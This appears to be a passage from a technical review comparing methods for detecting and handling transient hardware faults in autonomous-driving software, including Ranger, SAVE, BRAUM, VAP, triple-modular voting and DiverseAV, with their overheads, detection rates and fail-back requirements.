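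Many of the detected errors would have done no harm. In the DiverseAV tests, 59% of the transient CPU faults that took effect neither stopped the software nor made the car unsafe, and an exact comparison would have reported many of them. Reporting harmless errors matters little if the processor can respond by repeating a few microseconds of work, but it matters more if the car has to stop.

### Duplicated computers

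Wan and colleagues ran Autoware on three identical computers that vote on the result. No injected error reached the commands, and the response time stayed the same. But the power used for driving functions rose from 175 to 473 watts, which cut their small electric vehicle's driving time from 7.7 to 5.6 hours.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving chip reportedly duplicates all its processing logic, with one copy as a backup, and NVIDIA's Orin chips reportedly allow full duplication in lockstep. These descriptions from 2024 are second-hand and do not establish how current cars use the hardware. A backup that takes over after a crash does not catch silent corruption unless something compares the two copies' outputs. A mismatch shows that one copy is wrong but not which one. With a third copy, the two that agree can outvote the faulty one.

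### Limits on network activations

Ranger, a lower-overhead method, protects only the neural network. It records the smallest and largest activations in fault-free runs, then clips any value outside that range. Many of the most harmful errors produce such values. Clipping takes very little time and does not report that a fault occurred.

Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger to Learning by Cheating, the research system whose network outputs points on the path ahead. They give results for four corrupted versions of the network, each with a fault in a different layer:

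| Layer with the fault | Accidents without limits | Accidents with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

The limits failed in the last layers because a clipped value can still be far from the correct one, and few layers remain to reduce the error. The end of the network therefore needs another kind of check. The test used only four chosen faults, so it cannot be used to estimate how often limits would help against random ones.

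Limits also miss every wrong value inside the normal range, and limits set too tightly will clip correct values in unusual scenes. The limits in this test came from drives in cloudy weather, where the improvement was clearest, but they also helped in rain and at sunset.

Deeper changes to the network can themselves reduce its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested RedNet, which replaces the activation functions with ones that better limit the spread of errors, and found that it reduced the accuracy of decision-making models for robots by more than half.

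### Checking GPU memory with SAVE

SAVE, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the network unchanged and looks for flipped bits in GPU memory. It first sorts the bits of each value into three groups:

- **Robust bits** have almost no effect on the result, such as the lowest fraction bits.
- **Ranging bits** are the same for every value a layer can correctly produce. If a layer's outputs always lie between 0.1405 and 0.4926, for example, the first eight bits never change, so a simple range check exposes a flip in any of them.
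- **Vulnerable bits** are all the others. A flip in one of these can produce a plausible wrong value.

SAVE stores the values with the most vulnerable bits in a small region of memory that it assumes is error-free. NVIDIA's Orin has about 5 to 6 megabytes of such memory. The weights stay in ordinary memory. After each layer, SAVE copies that layer's weights to the CPU and compares them with a clean copy while the GPU calculates the next layer. It checks the range of other values in ordinary memory and repeats part of the calculation on the CPU in a simpler number format. If it finds an error, it restarts the network from the affected layer.

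Models protected by SAVE kept their accuracy with about 4,000 flipped bits, whereas three consecutive flips reduced the accuracy of unprotected models to below 5%. SAVE increased running time by about 8% on average and used 20% more CPU capacity. It added 10% to 15% to the running time of models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which cars often use.

These results cover image classifiers and robot-control models, not a driving stack. SAVE also assumes that registers, caches and CPU memory are correct. It therefore complements the DiverseAV detector, whose tests covered calculation errors and assumed that ECC protects the memory.

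### Checks on module outputs

BRAUM's protection checks Autoware's nodes as they run, but skips those whose errors later nodes should mask. For each frame, it predicts which branches the later nodes will take by assuming that they take the same ones as in the last frame. It then chooses the protection for the current node:

- If later nodes should mask an error fully, BRAUM does not check the node.
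- If they should only weaken it, BRAUM reacts only to large deviations.
- If nothing should mask it, BRAUM applies its normal threshold.

BRAUM checks each value against the mean and standard deviation of the last ten frames. It replaces a suspicious input with a value closer to the mean, and reruns the node if the output looks suspicious. In the velocity_set node, the branch prediction was wrong 2.7% of the time. After a wrong prediction, BRAUM repeats the frame from the first node that had too little protection, before any command goes out.

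Gan and colleagues tested four nodes:

| Node | Errors reaching the commands, unprotected | With BRAUM | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command gate | 80.6% | 8.3% | 50.1% |
| Command filter | 69.2% | 8.8% | 43.3% |
| Velocity setting | 36.3% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Lidar detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two nodes normally take less than 0.6 milliseconds, so even 50% more time adds little delay. On average, BRAUM took 55% less running time than checking every input and output, and it protected the command gate just as well. In a different driving scenario, 9.1% of errors from the gate got through, close to the 8.3% in the original scenario.

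False alarms caused 97.3% of the remaining failures in the command gate. In these cases, the input really had changed suddenly, but BRAUM replaced the correct value with an average of earlier ones. This is a serious weakness because a command to brake hard for a pedestrian is also a sudden change.

Rerunning a node does not help if the node has stored a wrong value, because the second run will use that value again. An error that grows slowly may never stand out from the last ten frames.

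The driver-assistance system openpilot has coarser checks. For example, it hands control to the driver if the planner cannot find a feasible path or the steering reaches its limit. In tests by Schmedding and colleagues, faults in openpilot's 50 most influential weights were far more dangerous than faults in random weights, but they led to handovers slightly less often (in 18.3% of runs, compared with 21.4%).

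### Matching the protection to the stage

Vulnerability-adaptive protection (VAP), which Wan and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids BRAUM's false alarms by using different methods for different stages. It checks perception and localization for outliers, and it runs planning and control, where correct values often change suddenly, on duplicated hardware. The table compares VAP with using one method throughout Autoware.

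| Protection | Errors reaching the commands | Time from sensor to command | Extra energy for driving functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 164 ms | – |
| Outlier checks | 24.2% | 245 ms | 33% |
| Running everything twice | 11.7% | 347 ms | 75% |
| Three computers | 0% | 164 ms | 170% |
| Saved checkpoints and a second computer | 0% | 610 ms | 92% |
| VAP | 0% | 173 ms | 4% |

Delay also reduces safety. At 33.5 m/s, a car travels 0.3 metres during the 9 milliseconds that VAP adds, and 15 metres during the 446 milliseconds that checkpoints add. Outlier checks tripled planning time, from 35 to 106 milliseconds, but added only 6 milliseconds to perception. Duplicating planning and control adds little overhead because they need little computing.

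Wan and colleagues conclude that their 0% failure rate can satisfy ASIL D, but their test does not establish this. The standard limits failures per hour, whereas a test without failures only sets an upper limit on the probability of failure per injection. By the rule of three, that limit depends on the number of injections, which they do not state.

### Voting on the final commands

Lucchetti and colleagues ran three copies of Apollo's control module. A small voting program compared commands that arrived within 5 milliseconds of each other and sent one to the car if at least two copies agreed. Otherwise it skipped that vote.

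The car stayed on course during a two-minute simulated drive through ten busy junctions, even though one copy was made to output random commands across the full range. The voter skipped fewer than 0.05% of votes and added 2 milliseconds of delay. Each extra copy needed 70 megabytes of memory. Perception uses nearly 7 gigabytes of GPU memory, so copying it would take far more memory.

Voting among three copies of the controller protects the stage where a single fault does the most damage in modular stacks. But all three copies receive the same trajectory, so the vote can't catch a planning error. The copies also share an operating system, which is a single point of failure.

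### How DiverseAV compares two copies

DiverseAV runs two copies of the driving agent on the same processors. One receives the even-numbered camera frames and the other the odd-numbered ones. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so the two copies should issue similar commands. A transient fault normally affects only one copy, and its commands then differ from the other's.

The two copies never agree exactly, because they receive slightly different images. Jha and colleagues therefore recorded the largest differences in three long fault-free drives. They stored separate thresholds for different speeds and accelerations and, for steering, different turning rates. DiverseAV averages the difference over several time steps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. A window of three steps, or 75 milliseconds at 40 frames a second, worked best.

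DiverseAV therefore does not stop the first wrong command. The car carries it out, and the comparison limits how many more follow.

The main results are precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of harmful faults that triggered an alarm). A fault counted as harmful if it caused an accident or a deviation of at least 2 metres.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Extra hardware |
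|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in one agent's commands | 0.17 | 0.52 | None |
| Two copies on separate processors, same images | 0.18 | 0.84 | Second set of processors and memory |
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 | Twice the memory |

Errors are hard to detect from a single agent's commands because a normal change from throttle to brake looks like one. Comparing two copies of the agent that receive the same images catches most harmful faults but also flags many harmless differences. Jha and colleagues tested this two-copy system in only 1,500 runs, so its precision is not strictly comparable with DiverseAV's.

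DiverseAV hardly increased processor use because each copy handles half the frames. Memory use doubled, from 431 to 862 megabytes of main memory and from 198 to 396 on the GPU. Each copy also detects changes later because its frame rate is halved, but in the tests the car's path stayed within 50 centimetres of the original agent's. A stack such as Apollo would be harder to convert because its sensors and commands run at different rates.

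The recall figure is weak evidence of how well DiverseAV detects transient faults, because only 6 of the 37 harmful GPU runs involved them. The other 31 involved permanent faults. DiverseAV missed four or five of the 37, and the paper does not report which, so it may have caught all six harmful transient faults or as few as one or two. The three-step window probably also inflates the results, because it appears to have been chosen using the same faults used to measure them.

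### Alarms without a fault

The precision of 0.87 applies only to runs with an injected fault. On the road, nearly every hour of driving is free of faults, so most alarms could be false even if the false alarm rate is very low.

DiverseAV raised no false alarms in 150 fault-free test runs, but these lasted only 30 to 60 seconds each, or about 75 to 150 minutes in all. That result is compatible with a rate of one or two false alarms an hour. At the illustrative rate of 1,000 FIT used earlier, a GPU fault would reach a live register only once in a million hours, so a detector that raised one false alarm every 1,000 hours would raise a thousand for every such fault.

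Exact comparison, as in lockstep, avoids this problem because two correct cores produce identical results. Any detector that must tolerate normal differences needs far longer fault-free tests than any published for DiverseAV.

### Check everything or only what matters?

Supporters of selective checks, such as Jha and colleagues, argue that most errors disappear anyway, so protecting every calculation wastes hardware and energy and causes needless stops.

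The weakness of this approach is that it relies on measured masking. BRAUM leaves the lidar detector unchecked because none of the detector's errors reached the commands in the tests. But masking can differ on another road, and BRAUM's formula can overestimate it. Gan and colleagues do not claim that their exact results apply to other stacks such as Apollo.

How much needless stops matter depends on how often faults occur. At 1,000 FIT, a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day and stopping for every live GPU error, would make 365 stops a year. Crashes and hangs would cause about 30 of those under any scheme. The other 335 would prevent only one or two unsafe events, but they amount to about one needless stop a year for every 3,000 cars. Unless the fault rate is much higher, the hardware and energy required are therefore a stronger argument against checking everything than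 the needless stops.

With PEEK, an exact check on a CPU needs about a quarter more chip area instead of double, which weakens the case for selective methods there. Planning and control, the stages where outlier checks work worst, often run on the CPU. None of these designs provides an exact check for GPUs with similarly low area overhead, so the case for selective methods is strongest in perception.

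### What the fail-back system has to do

A detector only raises an alarm. A fail-back system then has to bring the car to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval:

detection time + switching time + time for the car to respond ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

In the 50 km/h bend discussed earlier, a backup had 0.24 seconds to restore the steering. DiverseAV's three-step window would use 0.075 seconds of that and leave 0.165 seconds for the switch. A human driver could not take over in time, since Jha and colleagues cite a typical braking reaction time of 0.82 seconds.

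The detector usually raised the alarm well over a second before the collision. That gives a backup time to act, but not to stop the car from 33.5 m/s, which takes 5.6 seconds at 6 m/s². The backup must first replace the wrong command, keep the car in its lane and begin braking. It also needs data that the fault has not corrupted, because copying a wrong obstacle position from the failed software would make it repeat the mistake.

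Restarting the failed software is often too slow. Apollo's perception module took 3.7 seconds to restart in tests by Lucchetti and colleagues, and a car at motorway speed travels 124 metres in that time. Using the stored predictions described earlier, the car drove on normally in light traffic.

Such predictions become less reliable at higher speeds and near other road users, so the system also estimates how reliable they are. When the restart began one second before a busy junction, the system rejected the predictions, stopped the car and waited for perception to return. Lucchetti and colleagues suggest handling a failed prediction module with a separate, much simpler planner that steers the car to a safe place at the roadside, but they did not build it.

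Detection and fail-back remain largely untested together. The DiverseAV experiments assumed that a working fail-back system would take over after the alarm, while the Apollo experiments triggered the restart deliberately rather than in response to a detected error.
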